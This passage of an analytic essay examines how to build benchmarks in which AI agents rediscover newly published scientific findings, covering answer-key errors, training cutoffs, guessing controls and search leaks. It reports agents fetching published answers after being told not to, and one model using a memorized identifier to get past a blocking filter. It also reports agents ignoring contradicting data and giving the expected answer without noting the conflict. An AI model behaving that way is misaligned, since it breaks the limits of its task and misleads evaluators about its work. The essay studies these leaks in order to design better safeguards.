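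A stricter significance threshold makes the answer key more reliable but shrinks the pool of findings. In the *BioStudyBench* screening, a *p* value of 0.005 or less was one way to earn a high robustness rating. Applying that threshold to the surprising ideas would lower the false share from 36% to about 8%, but would also remove about three of the eight real effects.

Waiting for peer review also reduces the number of usable findings. At ICLR, decisions come 109 days after submissions become readable. With a similar delay, an evaluator who required acceptance could use only findings from the first 44 days of a 153-day window.

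Acceptance doesn't guarantee much either. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected if they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

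The result was similar in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2014, where two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *The Review Lottery (2026)* simulated two committees using ICLR data from 2017 to 2025, and the simulated disagreement for 2021 closely matched the actual disagreement at NeurIPS that year.

Reasonable reviewers can disagree about a paper's novelty or importance even when they agree that it is correct, so these disagreements don't mean that half the accepted papers are wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimate in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, after adjusting for generous and harsh reviewers, about half the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. They also point out that two committees can agree and both be wrong.

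Some of the disagreement was about correctness. In 2021, NeurIPS ultimately rejected four papers for what the organizers considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted each of them. A committee had chosen one of the four for special attention at the conference.

Reviewers can easily miss a flaw because each notices only a few of a paper's problems. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 reviews and estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues a large group would eventually raise. Only about a third of reviewers' criticisms also came up in the other committee. Reviewers make mistakes too. A language model judged that the final paper clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms, though authors may have fixed some of those problems after the review.

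In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published machine-learning papers for errors in formulas, calculations, tables and text. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of the ICLR papers. Experts checked 316 flagged mistakes of all kinds and confirmed 83.2%. In a separate test with planted errors, the system found 60% of them.

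The share of wrong reference answers could be much lower than 30%, because a mistake in a proof or a secondary table may not affect the finding used for the task. But the checker had access only to the papers, so it would miss many errors in their data or code.

### What a wrong reference answer does to a score

Suppose a share *w* of the reference answers is wrong, and an agent reaches the true answer with probability *s*. If each question has two possible answers, the agent passes when both it and the reference are right, or when both are wrong:

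P = (1 − w)s + w(1 − s)

If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 66%. The errors lower both scores and shrink the better agent's lead from 20 points to 16. Adding tasks with the same error rate would make these scores more precise but not more accurate.

The best models match about 95% of the *BioStudyBench* answer key, so few of its answers can be wrong unless the models make the same mistakes as the researchers.

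A reference answer can also be one of several defensible ones. One *BioStudyBench* task asks for the median share of costs that non-profit hospitals spend on administration. The paper's answer is 17.9%. One model used costs from before an accounting adjustment and answered 20.4%, and gave 17.4%, from another column, as an alternative. It failed because of an analytic choice that the question left open.

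Evaluators can catch some of these problems by rerunning a source paper's main analysis before using the paper in a test. This is practical for most of the pool because of the requirements for public data and affordable computing. A rerun can expose a coding error or an unstated choice, but it would repeat any flaw in the design, such as the poorly tuned training in the subliminal-learning study.

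## How quickly does a set of findings expire?

A rediscovery task expires for any model whose training cutoff is later than the date the finding first became public. The task remains usable for models with earlier cutoffs, so a set of tasks has no single expiry date. To compare several models, an evaluator has to use findings that first became public after the latest of their cutoffs.

Li and colleagues did this for the eight models in *BioStudyBench*, whose stated cutoffs span nine months. The table shows how many days of findings were new to each model by the end of September 2026, and an estimate of how many tasks those days would supply if every month yielded as many as July to September did.

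| Model | Stated cutoff | Days of new findings | Estimated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | 365 | 99 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | 304 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | 273 | 74 |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | 242 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 183 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 153 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 | 135 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 92 | 25 |

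Claude Opus 5.5 has the latest training cutoff of the eight models, so it determines when the window opens for all of them. Without it, the window would have opened on 19 May and included about 37 tasks instead of 25. An evaluator can still use earlier findings to measure an older model more precisely, but not to compare it with a model that may have been trained on them.

### The gap between cutoff and release

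A set starts to expire when a developer releases a model with a later cutoff. The next table shows the gap between cutoff and release for four recent models. If a cutoff is given only as a month, the gap starts on the last day of that month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 days |
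| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | by 10 November 2026 | up to 133 days |

The dates for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Anthropic's model pages, and the date for Fable 5.2 is the publication date of Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's date is the day OpenAI announced access for a limited set of organizations. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, which lengthened the gap.

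Stated cutoffs for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are harder to find. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices and test scores. It also compares the new model with Claude Fable 5.2, so GPT-6.2 Astra was probably released in November or later. If an evaluator used the release date as the cutoff, none of the *BioStudyBench* tasks would be eligible for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though its training data may end before July.

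Cutoffs move forward in jumps, probably because developers build several models on the same data. Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later listed January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A set of findings from September 2025 to January 2026 would have worked for the first three models and then expired completely with Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 came out only 12 weeks after Fable 5, but its cutoff is five months later. Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, so the *BioStudyBench* tasks are still new to it by the stated date.

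### Finishing a test before release

A short gap is a problem for anyone who needs results before the model's release, as outside testers often do. Help Net Security reported that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

If an evaluator needs 30 days to build the tasks and run the model, the last usable finding must appear at least 30 days before the release. The table shows what remains for two models and how many tasks that would produce at the *BioStudyBench* yield.

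| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From cutoff to release | 63 days (17 tasks) | 126 days (34 tasks) |
| After 30 days of preparation | 33 days (9 tasks) | 96 days (26 tasks) |
| With a 30-day safety margin as well | 3 days (1 task) | 66 days (18 tasks) |

At the lower yield of the machine-learning set by Wang and colleagues, even 96 days would supply only about four tasks.

Evaluators could save most of the preparation time by building tasks continuously, before they know the next model's cutoff. Once the developer tells them the date, they would discard tasks based on findings published before it. This wastes some work, and it can't increase the number of findings published after the cutoff.

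### Expiry month by month

The *BioStudyBench* shortlist shows how quickly findings from a three-month period can expire. Of its 2,131 papers, 913 first became public in July 2026, 698 in August and 520 in September. The 25 final tasks came from 7 of the July papers, 12 of the August papers and 6 of the September papers. The next table shows what would remain for a model with a later cutoff.

| New model's cutoff | Shortlisted papers lost | Tasks left | 95% margin near a 50% pass rate |
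|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 0% | 25 | ±20 points |
| End of July | 43% | 18 | ±23 points |
| End of August | 76% | 6 | ±40 points |
| End of September | 100% | 0 | |

July supplied 43% of the shortlisted papers but only 28% of the finished tasks, so a July cutoff would damage the test less than the shortlist suggests. An August cutoff would leave only six tasks, too few to measure a pass rate usefully.

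If a model released on 5 December 2026 had a training cutoff 63 to 133 days earlier, that cutoff would fall between 25 July and 3 October. Anywhere from about a quarter to all of the *BioStudyBench* tasks could then be too old for testing the model. If no developer releases a model less than 63 days after its cutoff, a set that closes on 30 September can't expire completely before 2 December.

Keeping the answer key private doesn't extend the time a set of findings stays usable, because the source papers are public. Publishing the key adds another text that a later model could learn the answers from.

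### ResearchGym after a year

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a well-documented example of expiry in machine learning. It gave agents the data, scoring code and existing methods from five conference papers, but removed the new method that each paper introduced. The agents had to invent a method that scored better than the existing ones (the baselines). *ResearchGym* is therefore a metric-driven test rather than a rediscovery test, but selecting papers by date works the same way in both.

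Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that had received awards or other distinctions at four conferences in 2025. They used GPT-5 to extract details such as the hardware each paper needed, filtered the list to 90, and chose five by hand. The five papers yield 39 sub-tasks, which differ in dataset or setting.

The agent, built on GPT-5, attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average. That run concerned methods for explaining predictions from time series, such as sensor readings. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, against 0.463 for the paper's own method, but its 0.525 on the other was below both the paper's method (0.602) and the best baseline (0.573).

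Garikaparthi and colleagues chose five papers to postdate GPT-5's stated cutoff of 30 September 2024. They checked the papers' arXiv dates and found that two had first appeared in October 2024. A third, on learning new image categories without forgetting old ones, reached arXiv in January 2025, but it was an ICLR 2025 paper, so its submission was probably readable in October 2024 too. Three of the five therefore probably became public only weeks after the cutoff.

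The table compares the papers with the cutoffs of four models.

| Subject of the source paper | First arXiv version | GPT-5 (Sept 2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Jan 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.8 27B (Sept 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and text | 21 October 2024 | New | Too old | Too old | Too old |
| Generating experience for reinforcement learning | 23 October 2024 | New | Too old | Too old | Too old |
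| Learning new image categories | 22 January 2025 | New | Too old | Too old | Too old |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 5 June 2025 | New | New | Too old | Too old |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 9 June 2025 | New | New | Too old | Too old |

The set had thus already expired for Claude Opus 4.5 when Garikaparthi and colleagues tested that model in the same study. It has also expired for all eight models in *BioStudyBench*, including Qwen3.8 27B, which has the earliest cutoff. Of the models on the later version of Anthropic's help page, only Claude Opus 3 has a cutoff (August 2023) that predates all five papers.

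Claude Opus 4.5 showed no visible benefit from any exposure. With missing results counted as zero, its scores averaged 24% of the published methods' scores, compared with 39% for GPT-5. But Claude had no valid result on three of the five tasks, so the comparison mostly reflects failures to finish.

Another experiment by Garikaparthi and colleagues suggests how much GPT-5 might have gained from remembering a paper's method. They gave the agent a short description of the missing method's main idea and ran it once on each task. The agent scored above its usual average on three tasks and below it on two, and still didn't beat any baseline. On the materials-science task, it reached 83% of the published score, compared with 49% in its best run without the hint. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one. A more capable agent might gain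 more from the same hint, in which case expired tasks would distort its score more.

### Drawing a new set for each generation

Expired tasks can be replaced with newer ones, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *ResearchBench* for this. They used a language model to extract the research question, background, sources of inspiration and main hypothesis from each of 1,386 papers in 12 fields. The tested models had to pick out the papers that inspired each study from a list of 75, form hypotheses and rank them, without running experiments.

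All the papers date from 2024, so the original set is now too old to test any model in *BioStudyBench*. Liu and colleagues planned for this by making the extraction automatic, so evaluators could run it on later papers as cutoffs advance.

Automatic extraction still needs checking. Five doctoral students reviewed 62 of the papers and found major errors in five and minor ones in six. The major error rate was about 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval from roughly 3% to 18%. The students covered only physics, chemistry, astronomy and materials science, so the rate could differ in the other fields. An evaluator would need to repeat this check for each new set, because a change in the error rate could raise or lower every model's score.

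Li and colleagues also plan to collect a new window of papers for each generation of models. Updating a rediscovery test this way takes more work, because each new finding must also be usable as a task. Wang and colleagues have added tasks to FIRE-Bench, so its scores are comparable only if evaluators report which tasks they used.

A new set can also be easier or harder than the old one. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol to guess the results of all 2,131 shortlisted papers from the research questions alone. Among papers that reported an effect, it correctly guessed the direction and significance for 85% of papers from July, 82% from August and 83% from September. By this measure, difficulty hardly changed over the three months.

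GPT-6 Sol's accuracy varied much more by data source. It was right about 87% of the effects in papers based on NHANES, but only 62% of those in genetic studies. Its expected accuracy would be 82% on a set with 20 NHANES papers and 5 genetic studies, and 67% if those proportions were reversed. This 15-point difference would come entirely from the choice of papers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping the mix of sources roughly constant across windows, if each window contains enough papers from each source.

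The selection method can also change the difficulty from one set to the next. Li and colleagues favoured findings that GPT-6 Sol failed to predict. A stronger model would probably predict more findings and leave only harder ones for the next set. Using GPT-6 Sol again would keep the standard the same, but that is possible only while OpenAI offers the model.

### Linking an old set to a new one

School exams often reuse some questions from earlier years so that examiners can compare the difficulty of different exams. A rediscovery test can't do this with expired tasks, because the new model may have read the answers. Only a few tasks, from the end of the old window, may still be eligible. In *BioStudyBench*, an August cutoff would leave only the six from September.

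The evaluator can instead run an older model on the new tasks. Its cutoff is earlier than both sets, so both are new to it. Let *S*(*A*, 1) be the older model's score on the old set, and *S*(*B*, 2) the newer model's score on the new set. The difference between them has two parts:

S(B, 2) − S(A, 1) = [S(B, 2) − S(A, 2)] + [S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)]

The first bracketed part compares the two models on the same tasks, and the second shows how much the older model's score changes between sets.

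Suppose model A passes 60% of the old set and 70% of the new one, and model B passes 75% of the new one. B is 5 points better than A on the same tasks. Comparing B's score on the new set with A's score on the old set would show a 15-point difference, but 10 of those points come from the change of tasks.

To compare these two models, the evaluator could report their scores on the new set. The old set becomes useful for comparing them with a third model that is no longer available. If model C scored 50% on the old set, 10 points below A, then B's estimated lead over C is 10 + 5 = 15 points. Each added comparison increases the uncertainty. If both comparisons have independent margins of ±15 points, the combined margin is about ±21 points.

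This estimate assumes that A's lead over C would be the same on the new tasks. That is less likely when a score is close to 100%, as it is for the best models on *BioStudyBench*. If another model passed 95% of the new set in the example above, subtracting the 10-point change would put it at 85% on the old set. Assuming the same change in log-odds, which are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a pass rate *p*, would put it at 92% instead. Running several older models with different scores would help show which assumption fits better.

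The older model must also work under the same conditions in both tests, including the agent software, tools, time limit and scoring program. Changing the software alone can have a large effect. When Garikaparthi and colleagues added a tool for running experiments in parallel, the GPT-5 agent's average fell from 39% of the published scores to 13%. In one case the agent saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them. An evaluator who changed the software between sets could mistake the effect of that change for a difference in the sets' difficulty.

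### When the older models are gone

Linking requires access to at least one model that took the earlier test. Anthropic says it will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, a year after its release. The company already classes Fable 5 as a legacy model and guarantees access only until 9 June 2027. An evaluator who makes a new set every three months could therefore count on Fable 5 for about four sets.

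Companies can also remove models from their consumer products. In the earlier version of its help page, Anthropic announced that it would soon remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the model selector. The later version includes neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Opus 4.5, the model used in *ResearchGym*, although developers may still be able to access them in other ways.

If the evaluator no longer has any model from the earlier test, they can't reliably compare scores between the old and new tasks. They can't run the retired models on the new tasks, and the new model's score on the old tasks might partly reflect memory of the findings. The evaluator could compare the two sets by data source, type of question and expert ratings of difficulty, but this would only suggest whether one set was harder.

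Evaluators can avoid this by including open-weight models in every test and keeping copies of their files. In *BioStudyBench*, GLM 5.3 passed 81.3% of tasks with data and tools, and Qwen3.8 27B passed 56.0%. Either could attempt new tasks years from now if the evaluator also preserves the software around it. It would be better to keep both, because the weaker model may be a poor guide to how hard the new tasks are for the strongest models.

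## What besides research can produce the right answer?

Even if a finding was published after the model's training cutoff, an agent can reach it without doing the research. It can guess the result from general knowledge, or it can find the published paper on the web during the test, which is a search leak.

### Guessing the results of 2,131 papers

Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of the 2,131 papers shortlisted for *BioStudyBench*, all published after the model's training cutoff. The model predicted the direction and statistical significance of each result, predicted a number, and stated whether it recognized the finding.

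GPT-6 Sol got both the direction and the significance right for 83% of the papers that reported an effect. Its numerical guesses fell inside the papers' 95% confidence intervals 52% of the time. For papers that found no significant effect, it was right only 16% of the time.

Memory probably explains little of the 83% accuracy. GPT-6 Sol reported not knowing 85% of the findings and being unsure about the rest, and it still matched 81% of the effects it reported not knowing. A model's own account is weak evidence, but the monthly figures in the previous section support it. If some training data ran past the stated cutoff, it would probably cover July better than September, and accuracy should fall over the three months. It fell by only 2 points, with a margin of about ±4.5. Memory may still have had a small effect, but it could explain most of the 83% only if the training data covered all three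 months equally well.

The more likely explanation is that many of the papers ask familiar questions. A model that has read many studies linking body fat to disease can predict the result of the next one. Accuracy was highest for heavily used data sources, such as reports of drug side effects (97%) and a long-running Chinese survey of older adults (93%). But a model can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. For the side-effect papers, only 30% of the numerical guesses fell inside the confidence interval.

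### How publication bias helps a guesser

Researchers and journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, a pattern known as publication bias. Of the 1,774 shortlisted papers that either reported an effect or found none, 1,673 (94%) reported an effect. A model that always predicts a significant effect would therefore be right about significance for 94% of these papers and would only have to work out the direction of the effect.

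GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect for 61% of the null findings. A guesser's score therefore depends on the share of null findings in the set. At the rates above, GPT-6 Sol would correctly predict about 79% of the findings in a set where 6% are null, and about 50% where half are null.

An agent that always reports the expected effect would do well on most published findings. It would be wrong mainly when the result is unexpected, which is when an experiment is most useful.

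### Are machine-learning results as easy to guess?

Machine-learning results are also fairly predictable, at least in direction. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 proposed changes to programs for eight MLE-bench tasks. They asked for half the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, so a model couldn't do well by always predicting an improvement. Five models then predicted the new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change.

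The models got the direction right for 69% to 82% of the changes. They were worse at predicting the size. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, so its predictions explained about half of the variation in outcomes, and every model underestimated large changes. These were engineering changes rather than published findings, and the models could read the code, which an agent in a rediscovery test would first have to write. Still, the results suggest that a model has a good chance of guessing correctly when the answer is a direction.

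Other scientific questions are much harder to guess. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on predicting the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all published after 31 March 2025. The models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The models were older than GPT-6 Sol, and many of the questions required a number or a written explanation. Because guess rates differ this much, an evaluator has to measure the rate on the tasks and models in use rather than take it from another test.

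### The no-data control

A no-data control directly measures how often a model guesses the right answer. In *BioStudyBench*, each model attempted every task with data and search tools, and also from the question alone.

The table gives the average pass rates that Li and colleagues report. The last two columns show the improvement as a difference and as a share of the largest possible improvement.

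| Model | No data | Data and tools | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.7 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 | 67% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.7 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 | 68% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 | 55% |
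| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 | 42% |

GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 50.7 to 94.7 out of 100, gaining 44.0 of a possible 49.3 points, or 89%. Qwen3.8 27B gained 32 of a possible 76 points, or 42%.

The difference between a model's scores with and without data makes models that guess well look worse, because they have less room to improve. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra ranks below GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although it passed about 20% more of the tasks when it had data.

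The share corrects for this using the earlier recall-or-derive formula, solved for *s* and with guessing in place of recall. This assumes that the tasks a model can't guess are typical of the whole set. They may be harder, in which case the share understates how often the model could derive an answer. The share is also based on few tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed to guess only about 12 of the 25, so one task more or less would change its share by about 8 percentage points. The gap between its 89% and Claude Opus 5.5's 88% therefore doesn't show which model is better at deriving answers.

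Neither measure isolates the effect of analyzing data, because the tools also let agents read earlier studies, which could improve a guess. A third condition, with literature search but no data, would show how much that reading helps. Li and colleagues caution that the gains don't establish that an agent derived every correct answer itself. In their comparison of individual claims, models with access to data corrected 69–84% of the claims they had got wrong without it, and rarely overturned a correct one.

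FIRE-Bench doesn't include a control for guessing, so nobody knows how much of Claude Code's average F1 of 46.7 it could have reached without running experiments. An evaluator could find out by having the same model write a conclusion from the question alone and scoring it in the usual way. This takes little work compared with running the experiments.

In some tests, few answers can be guessed. Wan and Zhu questioned Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, about the 52 laboratory problems in *TwinLab-Bench*. It recalled none of the original conclusions and worked out only two of the answers.

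### What happens when evaluators remove guessable findings

Evaluators can also use a model's guesses to choose tasks. In the *BioStudyBench* screening, a paper could get no more than a "maybe" if GPT-6 Sol had predicted the direction and significance of its finding.

At the rates above, dropping every finding that GPT-6 Sol guessed would leave about a fifth of the pool, or 369 of 1,774 papers. These would include about 284 of the 1,673 effects and 85 of the 101 null findings, so null findings would rise from 6% of the pool to 23%.

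The remaining findings also include more odd pairings of cause and effect and probably more errors (see the section on usable findings). A score on them measures how an agent handles surprising results and may be a poor guide to its performance on ordinary research questions.

Tasks screened with one model can still be guessable for another. GPT-6 Astra passed half of the *BioStudyBench* tasks without data, even though they had been screened with GPT-6 Sol. Sol may have failed to guess some predictable findings by chance, and the screening lowered the ratings of guessable papers without excluding them all. Some numerical answers also have wide confidence intervals, so a guess is more likely to fall within them.

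An evaluator with few findings may do better to keep some guessable ones and report the no-data score beside the main one. The mix of questions stays more ordinary, but the guessable ones reveal less about the agent's experiments.

### Which correct answers came from the data?

A no-data control gives an average, so it can't show whether an agent used the data for a particular answer. When an agent could have guessed the answer, it may still analyse the data properly, or it may ignore the data and give its guess.

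Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this by changing the data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, each of which an agent could answer from a supplied dataset. For each question, they made one version of the data that lacked the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

In one run, the correct answer was a gene that Zhang and Li had deleted from the dataset. The agent noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as the only option left, and received full marks on the benchmark.

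Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% without any data. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence was missing, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. By this standard, the agents scored 41%.

The score with the data would be only 12 points above the no-data control here, although 41% of the answers tracked the evidence. That gain would be (95 − 83) / (100 − 83), or 71%, of the possible improvement, which is far higher than 41%. Neither the 12 points nor the 71% is an estimate of how many correct answers came from the data.

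Prior knowledge seems to be an important reason that agents ignored the evidence. In ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names.

Zhang and Li acknowledge that a scientist might reasonably distrust a dataset that contradicts well-established biology, but most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The fixed list of options also helped them, since they could answer by elimination. Rediscovery tests usually ask for a written conclusion, which makes elimination harder.

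### Should a good guess earn credit?

Predicting results well is part of scientific skill, which is why *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement about experiments, includes prediction. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment and can spend the computing budget on questions whose answers are uncertain. Bansal and colleagues' results imply, under a simple statistical model, that running only the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

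Researchers also need to know when they can trust a prediction, and models have been poor at indicating this. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, human experts and models rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

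A test of experimental work shouldn't give full credit for a correct answer based only on expectation. If an agent reports that accuracy is lowest in the middle of a long input because that sounds plausible, it hasn't shown that it could have discovered the opposite if that had been true.

An evaluator can respect both views by asking the agent for a prediction before it starts and scoring that prediction separately. The research score would then require evidence from the run, as Station's does. The most informative tasks are those where the agent predicts the wrong answer and then corrects it through experiments.

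### Why a new finding is easy to look up

An agent with a search engine can usually look up a finding published after its model's training cutoff, because the finding has to be public before an evaluator can use it. The invented finding in the earlier timeline, for example, would have been online for about three months by the day of the test. The research question given to the agent may also closely resemble the paper's title or abstract, which would make it a good search query.

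FIRE-Bench gave its agents access to the web. Wang and colleagues inspected the agents' logs and report that the agents followed their instructions to explore the question and didn't look up the source papers. The researchers considered blocking particular pages but couldn't do so inside commercial agents such as Claude Code. Inspecting logs is a weaker safeguard than blocking pages because it can find a leak only after it has happened. It is also laborious, since the logs often run to thousands of lines.

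Giving agents no web access, as in Station, is the safest choice, but it meant Du and Chung had to supply everything the agents needed, including trained models and software for running the experiments. The agents also couldn't search for earlier work, which human researchers normally do.

*BioStudyBench* takes a middle course, because finding and downloading the data is part of each task. Agents also need earlier literature to learn what the variables mean and how researchers usually analyse them. Li and colleagues combined several safeguards:

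- General web search is off, and the agent's programs can reach only approved sites for data and software.
- The literature and dataset tools request only records from before the cutoff, then check the date of every record again. They also remove links to later papers that cite a record.
- A blocklist covers the source paper's identifiers and its pages on the publisher's site.
- After each run, an audit looks up every paper the agent encountered or cited from memory and flags any that became public after the cutoff.

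The 17,429 tool calls returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. This is good evidence that the date limit worked, but Li and colleagues note that an accessible source could still contain an answer. For example, a data provider might add a summary of new results to an old page.

### Why a search engine's date filter is not enough

An ordinary search engine's date filter does not reliably give the same protection. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested filters set to return only pages from before a given date, using questions about events whose outcomes were already known. At least one returned page directly revealed the answer for 41.0% of the questions on Google and 54.8% on DuckDuckGo.

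Pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it made a model's forecasts look much better. On 93 yes-or-no questions, the model's average Brier score was 0.108 with these pages and 0.242 with pages that contained no later information. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why search date filters fail. A site may update a page without changing its date, or show current headlines beside an old article. The search engine may not know when a page first appeared. The engine's ranking can also reflect later events, so even the choice of old pages can hint at what happened. Testers can instead search a saved collection of pages from the right period, although the rankings could still hint at later events if the search software is newer than the pages.

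### What happens to scores when agents can look up the answer

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of blocking access to the answer. Its benchmark, SciConBench, uses Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical studies into one conclusion. The agent receives a review's question and writes its own conclusion from the literature, without running experiments. The main comparison used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models tested.

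Some models worked under three conditions: without tools, with open web search, and in a "clean room". The clean room removed search results that came from Cochrane's sites, had "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, or were published after the review. It also blocked pages that contained "Cochrane" or the review's title. The table shows average F1 on a 100-point scale.

| System | No tools | Open web | Clean room |
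|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.2 | 34.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.1 | 38.2 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9 | 21.3 | 19.4 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 39.2 | 22.0 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 50.8 | 33.7 |

The clean room lowered every system's score by 2.0 to 17.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 9.1 points from open search and lost 8.5 of them in the clean room. Jung and colleagues also saw agents retrieve the published conclusions after being told not to, which the agents in FIRE-Bench did not do. Searching the literature is the main work in SciConBench but a diversion from it in FIRE-Bench.

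Some of the drop may come from the filters removing legitimate material. In a check of 150 tool outputs, about 7% of what they removed was harmless. They caught about 97% of the leaks, and the ones they missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review.

Systems with open search could look up a review's conclusion, and submitting it would earn about 95 points, but the best of them scored only 50.8. An agent may fail to find the review or mix its conclusion with claims from other sources.

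Agents can also get around the filters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had memorized the permanent identifier of one review and used it to request the article directly from a database. Jung and colleagues then blocked such requests. A model is much less likely to have memorized the identifier of a paper published after its training cutoff, so choosing new findings gives some protection against this kind of search leak.

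### When a leak raises the score

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied leaks in six sets of medical questions, mostly with the open-source agent Tongyi DeepResearch. They distinguished pages that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that also gave the answer.

Only web pages that contained the answers consistently helped the agent. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, it found the answer online for 34 of 1,273 questions and got 33 of them right. It found the answer for about 24% of questions on MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and for under 1% on the newer MedXpertQA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 difficult biology and chemistry questions.

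How much an agent's score rises when it finds answers online depends on how well it would have done anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. A rediscovery test leaves more room for the score to rise. If an agent would otherwise score 20%, finding the answers to a tenth of the tasks would add 8 points, as in the earlier example of remembered papers.

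Restricting an agent to scholarly sources doesn't by itself stop it from looking up the answers. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, visited no pages with answers to the 100 MedQA questions. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. A rediscovery test built from PubMed papers would have the same weakness unless it used date limits and a blocklist.

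Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend isolated environments and full records of each agent's searches. Isolation takes extra care in machine learning because agents often need GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers also publish their papers' code and results. Evaluators can copy the required datasets, models and software into the test environment and then block both sites. If the experiments require calls to an outside model, they also need to turn off that model's web search and check its training cutoff.

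## What can be used instead of newly published findings?

If there are too few new findings, an evaluator can use unpublished findings or try to keep the model from accessing published ones. The evaluator can also set open problems whose solutions a computer can check, since these don't require a published answer.

| Alternative | What the model can't draw on | Supply of tasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
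| Unpublished findings | The result, in training or on the web | A few at a time | Experts' time, and a task that expires on publication |
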